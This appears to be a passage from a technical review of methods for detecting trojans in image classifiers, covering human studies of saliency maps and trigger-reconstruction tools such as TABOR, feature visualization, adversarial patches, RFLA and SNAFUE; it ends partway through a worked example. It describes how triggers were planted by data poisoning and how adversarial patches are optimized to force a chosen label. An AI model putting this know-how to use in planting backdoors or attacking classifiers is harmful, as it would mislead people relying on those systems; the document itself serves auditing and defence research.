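Been Kim and colleagues, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), tested whether people could tell from saliency maps whether a network relied more on a picture or on the caption printed on it. The right answer was always the picture, but the 50 crowdworkers were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. In one case, people thought the caption mattered more although the network relied far more on the picture, so they suspected a shortcut that the network was hardly using. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) reports higher figures from a similar test, 72% for Grad-CAM and 66% for integrated gradients, but the judge there was apparently a prompted AI model, so they don't show how well people can read the maps.

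Sixt and colleagues ran the most careful naming study. It did not test attribution maps, but it is relevant because one of its explanations highlighted regions, and because of how well its simple alternative did. They generated pictures of two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. They made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, and gave the two animals differently shaped blocks. A network trained on these pictures relied most on the legs, then on color and block shape, and mostly ignored the background and the animal's posture.

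The main study had 240 participants, of whom 192 remained after the team removed careless or confused answers. Each person saw one kind of explanation and marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network:

- **Plain predictions.** People saw 50 pictures in a grid, sorted by how confidently the network called each one a Peeky or a Stretchy. They were right 80.8% of the time.
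- **Counterfactuals.** Each row showed an animal gradually changing in the way that would alter the network's answer. Accuracy was 84.5%, not significantly better than the grid's.
- **Concepts.** Each row showed five pictures with highlighted regions that corresponded to something the network had learned. Accuracy was 32.2%, well below the 50% that guessing would give.

The concept group was below 50% on all five attributes. About 81% of them called the background relevant, and about 68% called the color irrelevant. One participant wrote that they had expected only the legs to light up if the legs mattered, but the entire animal was highlighted in every image, which may help explain the errors. An animal's color and shape occupy the same pixels, so a highlighted region can't distinguish them. Ordinary attribution maps have the same limitation, and Sixt's team designed the pictures partly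 to expose it.

Grid users had trouble too. Only 59% recognized that color mattered, compared with 82% of those who saw counterfactuals. Many people expected a relevant color to separate the animals perfectly and dismissed it once they saw a blue Stretchy. In the 2023 benchmark, at least the patch trojans are easier in this respect, because each patch occupies its own part of the picture and works nearly every time.

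### Predicting the model's next answer

The best evidence for attribution maps comes from a prediction task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, again used wolves and huskies, with a similarly biased classifier and 242 participants. Each person studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. Some people saw maps while studying and others saw only the answers. Nobody saw a map during the tests, so participants had to apply whatever rule they had learned. The team chose the pictures so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so people who simply recognized the animal would do badly.

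A control group received heat maps from a program that marks eye-catching regions without using the classifier. This controls for the possibility that seeing any heat map makes people look harder.

The team repeated the experiment with two other classifiers, which had no planted flaw. One distinguished two families of leaves, and the other often confused red foxes with kit foxes. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last of the three tests.

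| What people studied | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Maps made without the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Saliency | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| Input × gradient | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |

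Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from one of the network's late layers, raised accuracy on the biased classifier by 21 percentage points. The Occlusion and SmoothGrad groups also did significantly better than the answers-only group over the three tests. This is a success for attribution, measured against a proper comparison group. After only the first five pictures, the Grad-CAM group was at 78% accuracy and the answers-only group at 56%.

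Conditions favored the maps because the snow or grass was visible in the photographs, lay outside the animal's outline, and was easy to recognize. The fox images lacked these advantages, and no map helped significantly with them. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows people where to look but not what matters there. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, the user still doesn't know whether the network is responding to their size, shape or color. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. By this reasoning, a smiley on a church should be an easy case, since the smiley looks like nothing else in the picture.

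They also found that the standard computed test of whether a map reflects the network did not predict which maps helped people. Maps that scored higher on the test may even have helped slightly less.

An earlier study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), was less encouraging. Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues asked people to predict a network's output with and without maps. People were worst at predicting the network's mistakes, which are the cases that matter to someone looking for a flaw. On average, they predicted correctly for 79% of pictures in which the network correctly detected an object, but for only 47% of its false detections and 37% of the objects it missed. People who saw maps mentioned more of the details the maps highlighted, but they were no more confident in their predictions.

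### Example images as the alternative

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared attribution maps with example pictures. Their network had no planted flaw, and people judged only whether its label for each picture was right, a narrower task than noticing that a model is defective. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the network's confidence. One group saw nothing else, while others also saw either an attribution map or the three training pictures of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the one shown. Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because the team had slightly altered the pictures to fool the network.

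| Extra help | ImageNet (161 people) | Dog breeds (159 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the network's confidence in its label. On ImageNet, example pictures helped most, and adding Grad-CAM to the label and confidence barely helped. In a follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who used examples averaged 77% and the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68%.

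The advantage of examples is less general than these figures suggest. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either examples or extremal perturbation than with no help. Three pictures of a nearly identical breed can make a wrong label look right. But when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, people with examples did best on dogs, at 82.9%.

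With the same weighting, heat maps did better on ImageNet, where they raised accuracy from 84.8% to as much as 88.8%. But the heat map made without the network also produced a gain over the network working alone. Some of the benefit may therefore come from drawing attention to the main object rather than from anything people learn about the network.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar comparison in medicine, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

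### Studies from 2025 and 2026

A short literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which people used attribution maps to look for a trojan or another planted flaw, though one may exist. The closest recent work uses other kinds of explanation. For *DEXTER* (2025), researchers trained a classifier with and without a planted gender bias. As part of a study with 100 crowdworkers, they asked how well automatically written reports reflected the bias or its absence. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether extra material in an explanation, such as accuracy statistics, could persuade people that a discriminatory model was fair and useful.

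Recent studies that show people heat maps mostly test whether the maps look good. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people guessed which object a map was meant to highlight. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants named the object in a picture from its heat map and a masked copy.

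Tests like these can even penalize a map for exposing a model's flaw. In *AIM* (2025), 107 people compared pairs of Grad-CAM maps and chose the one that focused more on the main object and less on irrelevant parts. If a model relied on a smiley pasted onto a picture of a church, a map that correctly highlighted the smiley would lose to one that highlighted the church.

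## Reconstructing a trigger from pixels

Unlike the attribution tools, the nine synthesis tools in the 2023 benchmark had to produce a fork-like image without being given a photograph of a fork. Three of them use an image generator already trained on photographs. The other six, which are TABOR, the adversarial patch and four versions of feature visualization, work without one.

### What every tool had to work with

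Casper and colleagues gave each tool the network's weights and the target class, which for the fork trojan is "cicada".

TABOR and the patch-making tools place their results in existing photographs, which were random for the universal trojans and came from the source class for the other four. Feature visualization makes an entire picture from scratch. This puts it at a disadvantage with the green star, which works only on wallets, because it has to synthesize the wallet as well as the star instead of starting with a photograph of a wallet.

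Each tool made 100 images per trojan, and Casper's team kept the ten with the lowest loss. A low loss mainly means that the network gives the target output, not that the image resembles the trigger. If the trigger is a fork and the target output is "cicada", this selection favors a picture of a cicada over a picture of a fork whenever the cicada has the lower loss.

The task did not include finding which class had a trojan. Someone auditing an unfamiliar network would have to do that too, and at 100 images per class, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes takes 100,000 images. Trojans limited to one source class are even harder to search for, because there are 999,000 ordered pairs of source and target classes.

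### TABOR

TABOR is a trigger-inversion method, meaning that it works backward from a target class to a pattern that produces it. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, developed it from an earlier method, Neural Cleanse. The search adjusts two things. The mask **M** has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel and determines where the trigger goes. The pattern **Δ** holds the trigger's colors. For a photograph **x**, the altered version is

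**x**ₜ = **x** ⊙ (1 − **M**) + **Δ** ⊙ **M**

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the photograph, and where it is 0, the photograph stays as it was. The basic search is then

minimize over **M** and **Δ**: Σᵢ *L*( *f*(**x**ᵢ ⊙ (1 − **M**) + **Δ** ⊙ **M**), *y*ₜ )

Here *f* is the network, *y*ₜ is the target class, and *L* is small when the network gives that class a high probability. The sum runs over many photographs, so the same mask and pattern have to work on all of them.

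The trouble is that this has useless solutions. Set the mask to 1 everywhere and let the pattern be a photograph of a cicada. The network outputs "cicada" every time, the loss is close to zero, and there is no fork. Guo and colleagues ran the basic search on two traffic-sign classifiers, one with a trojan and one without, and looked at the wrong answers it produced. Some were scattered specks and some were huge. Others were a sensible size but covered the sign itself. Even when the search found the real trigger, it tended to include a lot of surrounding material. They added a penalty for each problem:

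- **Size.** *R*₁ = λ₁ *E*(**M**) + λ₂ *E*((1 − **M**) ⊙ **Δ**), where *E* adds two standard measures of magnitude, the L1 and L2 norms. It favors a small mask and discourages stray color outside it.
- **Scatter.** *R*₂ adds up the squared differences between neighboring values of the mask, and does the same for the stray color. A compact blob has a lower total than the same number of separate dots.
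- **Blocking.** *R*₃ = λ₅ *L*( *f*(**x** ⊙ (1 − **M**)), *y*ₜᵣᵤₑ ). This blacks out the masked area and checks whether the network still gives the photograph its true label. The full-size cicada fails badly, because nothing of the photograph is left.
- **Surplus.** *R*₄ = λ₆ *L*( *f*(**M** ⊙ **Δ**), *y*ₜ ). This puts the trigger alone on a black background and checks that it still produces the target class.

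The weights λ start small. The program multiplies them all by a fixed factor whenever the current trigger fools the network often enough, and divides them by it otherwise. This lets the search find a trigger that works before the penalties start to shape it.

Casper's team describes TABOR's additions only as penalties on the feature's size and norm, so it is unclear whether their version included the other terms. The surplus penalty would have been a poor fit for the green star, because a star on a black background, with no wallet around it, should not produce "orangutan". The team also calls Neural Cleanse "unregularized", but it had one penalty, on the trigger's size.

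In the original experiments, the target class was unknown, so Guo's team searched for a trigger for each class and used a statistical test to pick out any class whose trigger looked abnormal. They always planted their triggers in the same corner of the picture, whereas Casper's team planted the smiley at random locations. Because the smiley works anywhere, every location is a correct answer, but the search produces one fixed mask and can only place the smiley at one of them.

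Casper and colleagues reproduced TABOR's original results on small triggers, but when they retuned the method for their own network, the resulting images looked essentially like random noise. They note that TABOR's developers had recovered triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty with larger and more complex ones. Complexity seems to be the bigger problem. Guo's team tested ImageNet triggers from 20×20 to 100×100 pixels. At 60×60, close to the 64×64 patches of the 2023 benchmark, the restored mask covered 93% of a plain black square in either of two corners, but only 12% of a Firefox logo in one corner and 15% in the other. Most of the marked area lay on the logo, which was enough to show that a trojan existed and where its trigger went. But a person who sees an eighth of a logo may not recognize it, and the benchmark's smiley and clownfish triggers are more like the logo than like the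 black square.

For the fork trojan, TABOR has to find one outline and one set of colors that make the network label every source photograph "cicada". The network learned this trojan from forks of many shapes in many positions, so there is no single fork for TABOR to recover.

The style trojans needed different settings, because a small compact mask can't represent a texture that covers the whole picture. Casper's team used a uniform mask and relaxed the penalties. If the mask has the value *m* everywhere, the altered picture becomes

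**x**ₜ = (1 − *m*)**x** + *m***Δ**

which is the same overlay at the same strength on every photograph. Style transfer instead follows each photograph's own layout, so even the best overlay only approximates the jellybean trigger.

### Feature visualization

The benchmark includes four versions of feature visualization, which combine two choices of neuron with two ways of representing the picture. The neuron is either the target neuron, which is the output unit for the target class (here "cicada"), or an inner neuron, which is a unit in an earlier layer.

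In general form, the search is

maximize over *z*: the average over random transformations *T* of *a*(*T*(*g*(*z*)))

where *z* is the set of numbers that the search adjusts, *g* turns those numbers into a picture, and *a* is the neuron's activation. The computer starts from random values, calculates how the activation would respond to a small change in each number, shifts all the numbers a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used 2,560 of these steps.

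For an output neuron, they recommend maximizing the raw score rather than the probability the network computes from it. The easiest way to raise the probability of "cicada" is often to lower the scores of the other classes, which can be done without adding anything cicada-like to the picture. Casper's team also visualized the raw-score neurons.

If *z* is the list of pixel values and there are no transformations, the result is mostly noise: fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why, but they think an important cause is that many networks skip pixels or pool them together between layers, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the derivatives.

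The transformations help because these patterns depend on exact alignment. A checkerboard that lines up with the network's sampling grid stops working when it moves by a pixel, but a fork is still recognizable after the same shift. In the 2017 article, the program shifted the picture at each step by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

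### Two pictures of the same neuron

The Fourier version represents the picture as a sum of waves. Broad waves make large areas of light and dark, and fine waves make edges and grain. The search adjusts the strength of each wave, scaled to reflect how strong such waves usually are in photographs, where fine waves are much weaker than broad ones.

How fast a wave grows depends on the square of its scale. Suppose a wave with scale *s* appears in the picture at strength *sz*, where *z* is the value being optimized, and let *g* be the derivative of the activation with respect to that strength. A step of plain gradient ascent changes *z* in proportion to *sg*, and so changes the picture in proportion to *s*²*g*. If a fine wave has a tenth of the scale of a broad one, it grows a hundred times more slowly for the same derivative. The method makes a similar correction for color, using the correlations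 between colors in the training pictures.

None of this rules any picture out. Olah's team notes that fine patterns can still form if the derivatives push toward them consistently.

A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, does rule pictures out. (Casper's paper expands the C as "convolutional", which is a slip.) It is a small neural network that takes in the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its color:

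(*x*, *y*) → (red, green, blue)

Running the small network, a CPPN, on every coordinate produces the picture. The search adjusts the network's weights rather than the pixels. Since neighboring pixels have nearly the same coordinates, they tend to get similar colors, and changing one weight alters large parts of the picture at once. Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, found that the major shapes appear first and the details later, and that deeper CPPNs produce finer details. Tesfaldet and colleagues (2019), in *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis*, describe the results as overly smooth. A CPPN therefore suppresses noise but also removes some real detail.

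The same neuron can yield two different pictures, even when the quantity to maximize is the same, because the search only climbs to a nearby peak and there are many peaks. Mordvintsev and colleagues explain that changing the representation of the image changes which starting points lead to which peak. A CPPN also can't reach some peaks, since it can't draw every picture.

After the poisoning, the "cicada" neuron's activation probably has at least two kinds of peak, one for pictures with insects and one for pictures with forks. The team relabeled 1 picture in 1,500, which added about 850 fork pictures to a class that has roughly 1,300 pictures of its own. Around two in five of the "cicada" pictures in the poisoned training set therefore showed forks.

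A single run still shows only one peak. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, and they suggest adding a term to the objective that rewards differences among several pictures of the same neuron. The benchmark instead made 100 pictures and kept the ten with the highest scores, which tends to reduce variety. If the insect pictures score slightly higher than the fork pictures, all ten could be insects.

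### Inner neurons

An inner neuron might respond to forks and little else, so visualizing it could show the fork without the insects. To choose which neurons to visualize, Casper's team passed validation photographs through the network and doubled the activation of each neuron in the penultimate layer, one at a time. They measured how much this raised the target output on average, then visualized the ten neurons that raised it most.

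In a ResNet50, the raw score for "cicada" is a weighted sum of the 2,048 activations in this layer plus a constant:

score = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*h*ⱼ + *b*

Doubling *h*ⱼ adds exactly *w*ⱼ*h*ⱼ to the score. So the procedure ranks each neuron by its weight times its average activation on validation photographs.

This is a poor way to find a trigger that is rare or absent in those photographs. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 3 when there is a fork and 0 otherwise, and a weight of 0.5 toward "cicada". If 33 of the 50,000 photographs contain forks, its average activation is about 0.002 and its ranking score about 0.001. A neuron that responds to foliage, with an average activation of 0.4 and a weight of only 0.05, would rank higher, with a score of 0.02. A neuron that responded only to the smiley would score zero, because none of the validation photographs contains the smiley.

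Visualizing inner neurons helped people less than visualizing the target neuron, and Casper and colleagues offer two likely reasons. One is that a network generally recognizes a feature through a pattern of activity across many neurons, so there may be no single fork neuron. The neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars supports this, and it led Olah's team to doubt that single neurons are the right units for understanding a network. The other is that ten neurons linked to "cicada" will bring in many features that have little to do with the trigger. A person then sees ten pictures of different things and can't tell which one matters.

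Some of the pictures were also blank. Casper's team used off-the-shelf visualization code from the Lucent library, and where all ten runs failed, the paper shows a grey square. The captions mention these failures for both sets of inner-neuron pictures but for neither set of target-neuron pictures. Part of the poor result for inner neurons may therefore be a software problem that better code could fix without changing the method.

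### The adversarial patch

An adversarial patch is a small picture that makes a network output a chosen class when someone places it in a scene. Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) as an attack on networks with no trojan. In one demonstration, a network labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the patch, printed as a sticker, on the table, the network changed its label to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

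They found the patch *p* by solving

maximize over *p*: the average over *x*, *t* and *l* of log Pr( *ŷ* | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*) )

where *ŷ* is the target class and *A* pastes the patch into photograph *x* at location *l* after a transformation *t*, such as a rotation or a change of size. All three are random, so the patch can't depend on a particular background or position. This is a closer match to the smiley trojan than TABOR's fixed mask is.

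Casper's team started from random pixels and added a penalty on total variation, which measures how much neighboring pixels differ. They credit this penalty to Brown's team too, but the published objective doesn't include it. A row of eight pixels that alternates between black and white changes color seven times, while a row of four black pixels followed by four white ones changes once. The penalty therefore discourages grainy noise, but it also discourages the sharp, closely spaced edges of real objects, such as a fork's tines.

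Averaging the logarithm of the probability causes a bigger problem for the fork trojan. Suppose a realistic picture of a fork works about as often as the planted trigger does, giving "cicada" a probability of 0.9 in 31% of photographs and 0.01 in the rest. Its average logarithm is about −3.2. A muddled texture that gives "cicada" a probability of 0.1 in every photograph has a better average, −2.3. The search would therefore favor the texture, even though a person needs to see the fork. The smiley works 96% of the time, so with the same probabilities its average would be about −0.3, well above the texture's.

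Even when a trigger works every time, the search may find a different pattern that activates the target class more strongly. Brown and colleagues found that their patch was far more effective than an ordinary picture of a toaster pasted in at the same size. They think this is because a classifier has to choose one label for a scene with several objects, and so learns to pick out the most conspicuous one. A patch can be more conspicuous to the network than any real object. If some synthetic texture is a stronger signal for "cicada" than any fork or insect, the search will tend toward that texture.

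A patch that makes a network output "toaster" can be disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign without losing much of its effect. Someone who looked at that patch would describe a peace sign, which has nothing to do with why the network outputs "toaster". So when a synthesized patch looks like a fork, the resemblance alone doesn't prove that the network is responding to the fork. One way to check is to paste a photograph of a real fork into other pictures and see whether the label changes.

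Pixel-level patches are still used as a first step. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* used the same trojaned network, and the code for one entry trains a trigger for a given target class starting from random pixels, then refines it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

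## Reconstructing a trigger with an image generator

A search over pixels can produce any picture, including noise and textures that nobody can name. The other three synthesis tools in the 2023 benchmark instead search the pictures that an image generator can draw. All three derive from robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA), a method that *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) introduced both to attack image classifiers and to learn about their flaws. The attacks are "feature-level" because they use things a person can describe, such as stripes or colored balls, and "robust" because they work across many backgrounds and positions.

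### The generator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator scores generated pictures and real photographs on how real they look. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two groups apart and the generator to raise the scores of its own pictures, until those pictures look much like photographs.

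Brock, Donahue and Simonyan introduced BigGAN, a large GAN for ImageNet pictures, in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018). Its generator takes a class as well as random numbers, so a user can request a goose or a wallet. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) explains that the class enters through batch normalization, a step that rescales the activations inside the network. A user can't request a fork this way because Casper's team chose natural-feature triggers that are not ImageNet classes, so a search has to change something inside BigGAN to produce one.

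### Searching inside the generator

RFLA changes the activations between the generator's blocks of layers. One round of the search goes like this:

1. Run the generator on some random numbers, up to a chosen block.
2. Add a perturbation *δ* to the activations there, then run the remaining blocks. The result is a small picture, the patch.
3. Transform the patch at random, for example by blurring or rotating it, and paste it at random locations into a batch of photographs.
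4. Run the classifier on these photographs and measure how far its outputs are from the target class. Calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each number in *δ*, and shift *δ* in the direction that lowers the loss.

In symbols, the search is

minimize over *δ*: the average over *x*, *t* and *l* of *L*( *f*(*A*(*x*, *δ*, *t*, *l*)), *ŷ* ) + *R*( *A*(*x*, *δ*, *t*, *l*) )

where *f* is the classifier, *ŷ* is the target class, and *A* makes the patch from *δ*, applies the transformation *t* and pastes it into photograph *x* at location *l*. *L* is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the target class. *R* is a penalty on the picture's appearance.

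Apart from *R*, this is the objective that Brown and colleagues used for pixel-level patches, but the search adjusts *δ* instead of pixel values. One drawback therefore remains, because the loss is still lower for a pattern that works moderately well in every photograph than for a realistic fork that works in a third of them. The hope is that the generator has trouble drawing such a pattern unless it looks like something recognizable. This is not guaranteed, since a large enough *δ* can push the generator's activations far from any that occurred in training.

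Casper and colleagues also tried two other ways of inserting a feature. A "region" attack starts with a complete generated picture and replaces the activations that produce one square of it. A "generalized patch" attack cuts out the part of the picture that a region attack changed most, whatever its shape, and overlays it on other photographs. Square patches generally worked best, and the 2023 benchmark uses patches.

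### Keeping the patch from looking like the target

If the target class is "cicada", a patch that shows a cicada would lower the loss and say nothing about forks. The penalty *R* has three optional terms, which the team calls disguise terms, to steer the search away from such patches:

*R*(*a*) = λ₁ *TV*(*a*) + λ₂ *L*ᵣₑₐₗ(*D*(*P*(*a*))) + λ₃ *H*(*f*′(*P*(*a*))) − λ₄ *L*(*f*′(*P*(*a*)), *ŷ*)

Here *a* is the photograph with the patch in it, and *P* extracts the patch and enlarges it. The weights λ set the strength of each term.

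- **Smoothness.** *TV* is total variation, the penalty on differences between neighboring pixels. It applies in every version of the attack.
- **Realism.** *D* is BigGAN's discriminator. This term falls as the patch looks more like a real photograph to the discriminator.
- **Looking like some class.** *f*′ is a classifier that sees the patch alone, and *H* is the entropy of its output. With 1,000 classes, *H* is about 6.9 if all are equally likely and 0 if one class has all the probability. Lowering it favors a patch that clearly resembles something, and the search itself settles what.
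- **Not looking like the target.** The minus sign reverses the usual goal, so the search is rewarded when *f*′ gives the enlarged patch a low probability of being a cicada.

The method allows *f*′ to be the classifier under attack, but this would be a mistake with a trojaned network, which may well output "cicada" for a picture of a fork. The last term would then penalize the fork. A separate, clean classifier avoids the problem. Casper's team used two separate networks for *f*′ for a different reason. Both had been trained on images altered to fool them, which made the patches easier to interpret.

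The entropy term could also hinder a search for trojans. It rewards images that resemble one of the classes *f*′ was trained on, and an ImageNet classifier has no class for forks or smileys, so a picture that looks halfway between a fork and a spatula might score better than a picture of a plain fork.

### Seven versions of the attack

To see which parts of the method mattered, Casper and colleagues removed them in different combinations.

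| Version | What the search adjusts | Realism term | Some-class term | Not-target term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Generator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No Disc | Generator | No | Yes | Yes |
| No Ent | Generator | Yes | No | Yes |
| No Patch X-ent | Generator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only Gen | Generator | No | No | No |
| No Gen | Pixels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown et al. '17 | Pixels | No | No | No |

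For each version, they drew target classes at random and made patches until they had 250 disguised ones. A patch counted as disguised if the attacked network, a ResNet50 with no trojans, did not label it as the target class when given the patch alone. They then pasted each patch into 100 photographs and averaged the network's confidence in the target class.

The plain pixel-level patches, in the last row, were the weakest attacks and had the third-lowest rate of successful disguise. Among some of the other versions, stronger patches were less often disguised successfully, so no version was best at both. Every version beat ordinary photographs by a wide margin. When the team shrank real pictures of the target class to patch size and pasted them in, the average confidence was 0.0024.

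Brown's method starts pixel-level patches from random pixels, but Casper's team started every search from an image the generator had drawn, to keep the comparison even. Some of the finished pixel-level patches therefore still slightly resembled an object, though they had more fine-grained patterns and less coherent shapes than the generator's patches.

As a proxy for realism, the team recorded how confident another classifier, Inception-v3, was in whatever label it gave each patch. The "All" and "No Disc" versions scored highest, which suggests that the discriminator added little. But a classifier can be confident about a picture that makes no sense to people, and these experiments did not measure whether a person could name what was in a patch. The only human judgment came from the team, who thought the "All" patches looked best disguised.

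Even a well-disguised patch can mislead people about what triggers a label. One patch with the target "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane, and the network classified it as a crane at full size. But the crane has pufferfish-like coloring and patterns, which may stand out more when the patch is shrunk and the finer, crane-like details fade. Someone who concluded from this patch that cranes cause the label "pufferfish" could be wrong.

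The patches were robust. The team printed the ten strongest of another 100 disguised patches and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a backpack. The network's average confidence in the target class fell by less than half from the digital version, to 0.31, though it varied a lot between photographs. Lighting and camera angle change every pixel, so the effect can't depend on exact pixel values.

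### Checking an interpretation by copying and pasting

The crane shows why a patch is only a source of hypotheses. Casper and colleagues tested their hypotheses with copy/paste attacks, in which pasting one natural image into another unexpectedly makes the network misclassify the result. If a patch works because of the object people see in it, a photograph of that object should work too.

In their main example, they searched for patches that would make the network label bees as flies. The patches showed colored circles, which suggested that the network treats a bee plus colored balls as a fly. They therefore predicted that adding a traffic light, a real object with colored circles, would also make the network label a bee as a fly. The network labeled one bee photograph correctly with 55% confidence, but after they pasted in a picture of a traffic light, it labeled the photograph a fly with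 97% confidence.

This result shows that such an attack can work, but not how often. The researchers allowed themselves up to ten pictures of traffic lights, and they showed the six bee photographs, out of 50, in which the fly confidence rose most. A later test on a smaller network gives a better idea of the success rate. Ten natural patches that a program had chosen for the same pair of classes made the network classify bees as flies about 25% of the time, on average.

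The team also used feature visualization to look for the same flaws. The pictures that maximized the "fly" output showed little sign of traffic lights. The team's patches had also suggested that adding blue objects makes the classifier label Indian elephants as African ones, but the visualized African elephants were no bluer than the Indian ones. This is probably because feature visualization shows what is typical of a class by itself, while a patch search shows what has to be added to a given kind of photograph to get that class.

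An auditor who suspected an unknown trojan would need to run this check, but Casper's team did not need it for the trojan benchmark because they already knew the triggers.

### RFLA-Gen

The original method, which the benchmark labels RFLA-Perturb, needs a separate search for every patch. RFLA-Gen, one of the two variants that Casper's team added in 2023, changes the generator's weights *θ* and leaves the activations alone. Casper and colleagues give the clearest account of the procedure in their report on the 2024 competition, where they describe an entry that modified it (RFLA-Gen2). The generator makes patches, the program pastes them into photographs, and the trojaned network's loss toward the target class determines how the weights should change. Leaving out the penalties, this amounts to

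minimize over *θ*: the average over *z*, *x*, *t* and *l* of *L*( *f*(*A*(*x*, *G*_θ(*z*), *t*, *l*)), *ŷ* )

where *G*_θ is the generator and *z* is its list of random numbers. Because the average now runs over *z* too, the whole generator has to become a source of effective patches. Each new *z* then gives another patch almost for free, which makes it cheap to produce a large number and keep the best. Casper and colleagues describe the result as a distribution of patches and report that they look distinctly different from those of RFLA-Perturb.

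However, this loss does not reward variety. If one kind of image lowers the loss the most, the generator can learn to produce it for nearly every *z*. A large sample from such a generator contains hardly more information than a single patch.

### SNAFUE

Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings, or SNAFUE, automates the step from a synthetic patch to a natural one. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, wanted natural images for three reasons. People often find synthetic patches hard to describe. Even when they can describe one, the part they describe may not be the part that fools the network. And networks in real use often fail because of unusual natural features or combinations of them, which synthetic patches don't represent well. The program works as follows:

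1. Make 30 synthetic patches with RFLA and keep the ten that fool the network best.
2. Run these ten, and a pool of natural images, through the network under study. Record each one's activations in the penultimate layer. This list of numbers is the image's embedding, and images that the network represents similarly have similar embeddings.
3. Weight the embeddings of the synthetic patches, as described below.
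4. Discard every natural image for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely labels. Of the rest, take the 300 most similar to any of the synthetic patches.
5. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs at random locations, and keep the ten that raise the network's confidence in the target class the most.

According to the paper, the pool contains 265,457 images from the ImageNet validation set, TinyImageNet, and two collections that include many pictures of materials and textures. The listed dataset sizes add up to only 245,453, or 245,457 with the four patch triggers that the 2022 paper also lists, so one digit of the total may be a typo.

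The network needs to embed this pool only once and can reuse the embeddings for every target class. SNAFUE therefore takes far less computation than pasting all the images into photographs one by one. Making the synthetic patches takes up most of the running time.

SNAFUE fits awkwardly among the feature-synthesis tools, which are supposed to work without a dataset that contains the feature. To find a fork trigger, it needs pictures of forks, but they can come from any source, and nobody has to label them or know that forks are the trigger.

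### How SNAFUE weights the embeddings

Ten patches that all fool the network in the same way should have something in common, and the weighting tries to pick that out. Let *V*ᵢⱼ be the activation of neuron *j* for synthetic patch *i*. For each neuron, the program computes the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ over the patches, and from them a weight:

cvⱼ = σⱼ / (μⱼ + ε)

*w*ⱼ = 1 − cvⱼ if cvⱼ is at most 1, and 0 otherwise

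The small number ε prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds equally to all the patches has a weight near 1, and a neuron whose response varies greatly has a weight of 0.

Each patch also has a weight, which depends on its success. If patch *i* raises the network's average confidence in the target class by *r*ᵢ, then

*h*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ)

so the best patch gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The weighted embedding is *h*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*V*ᵢⱼ.

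The following invented example has three patches for the fork trojan and three neurons, one that responds to thin parallel lines, one to metal and one to grass.

| | Lines | Metal | Grass | Rise in "cicada" confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Patch B | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Patch C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 4 | 2 | 2 | |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0 | 3.46 | |
| cv | 0.25 | 0 | 1.73 | |
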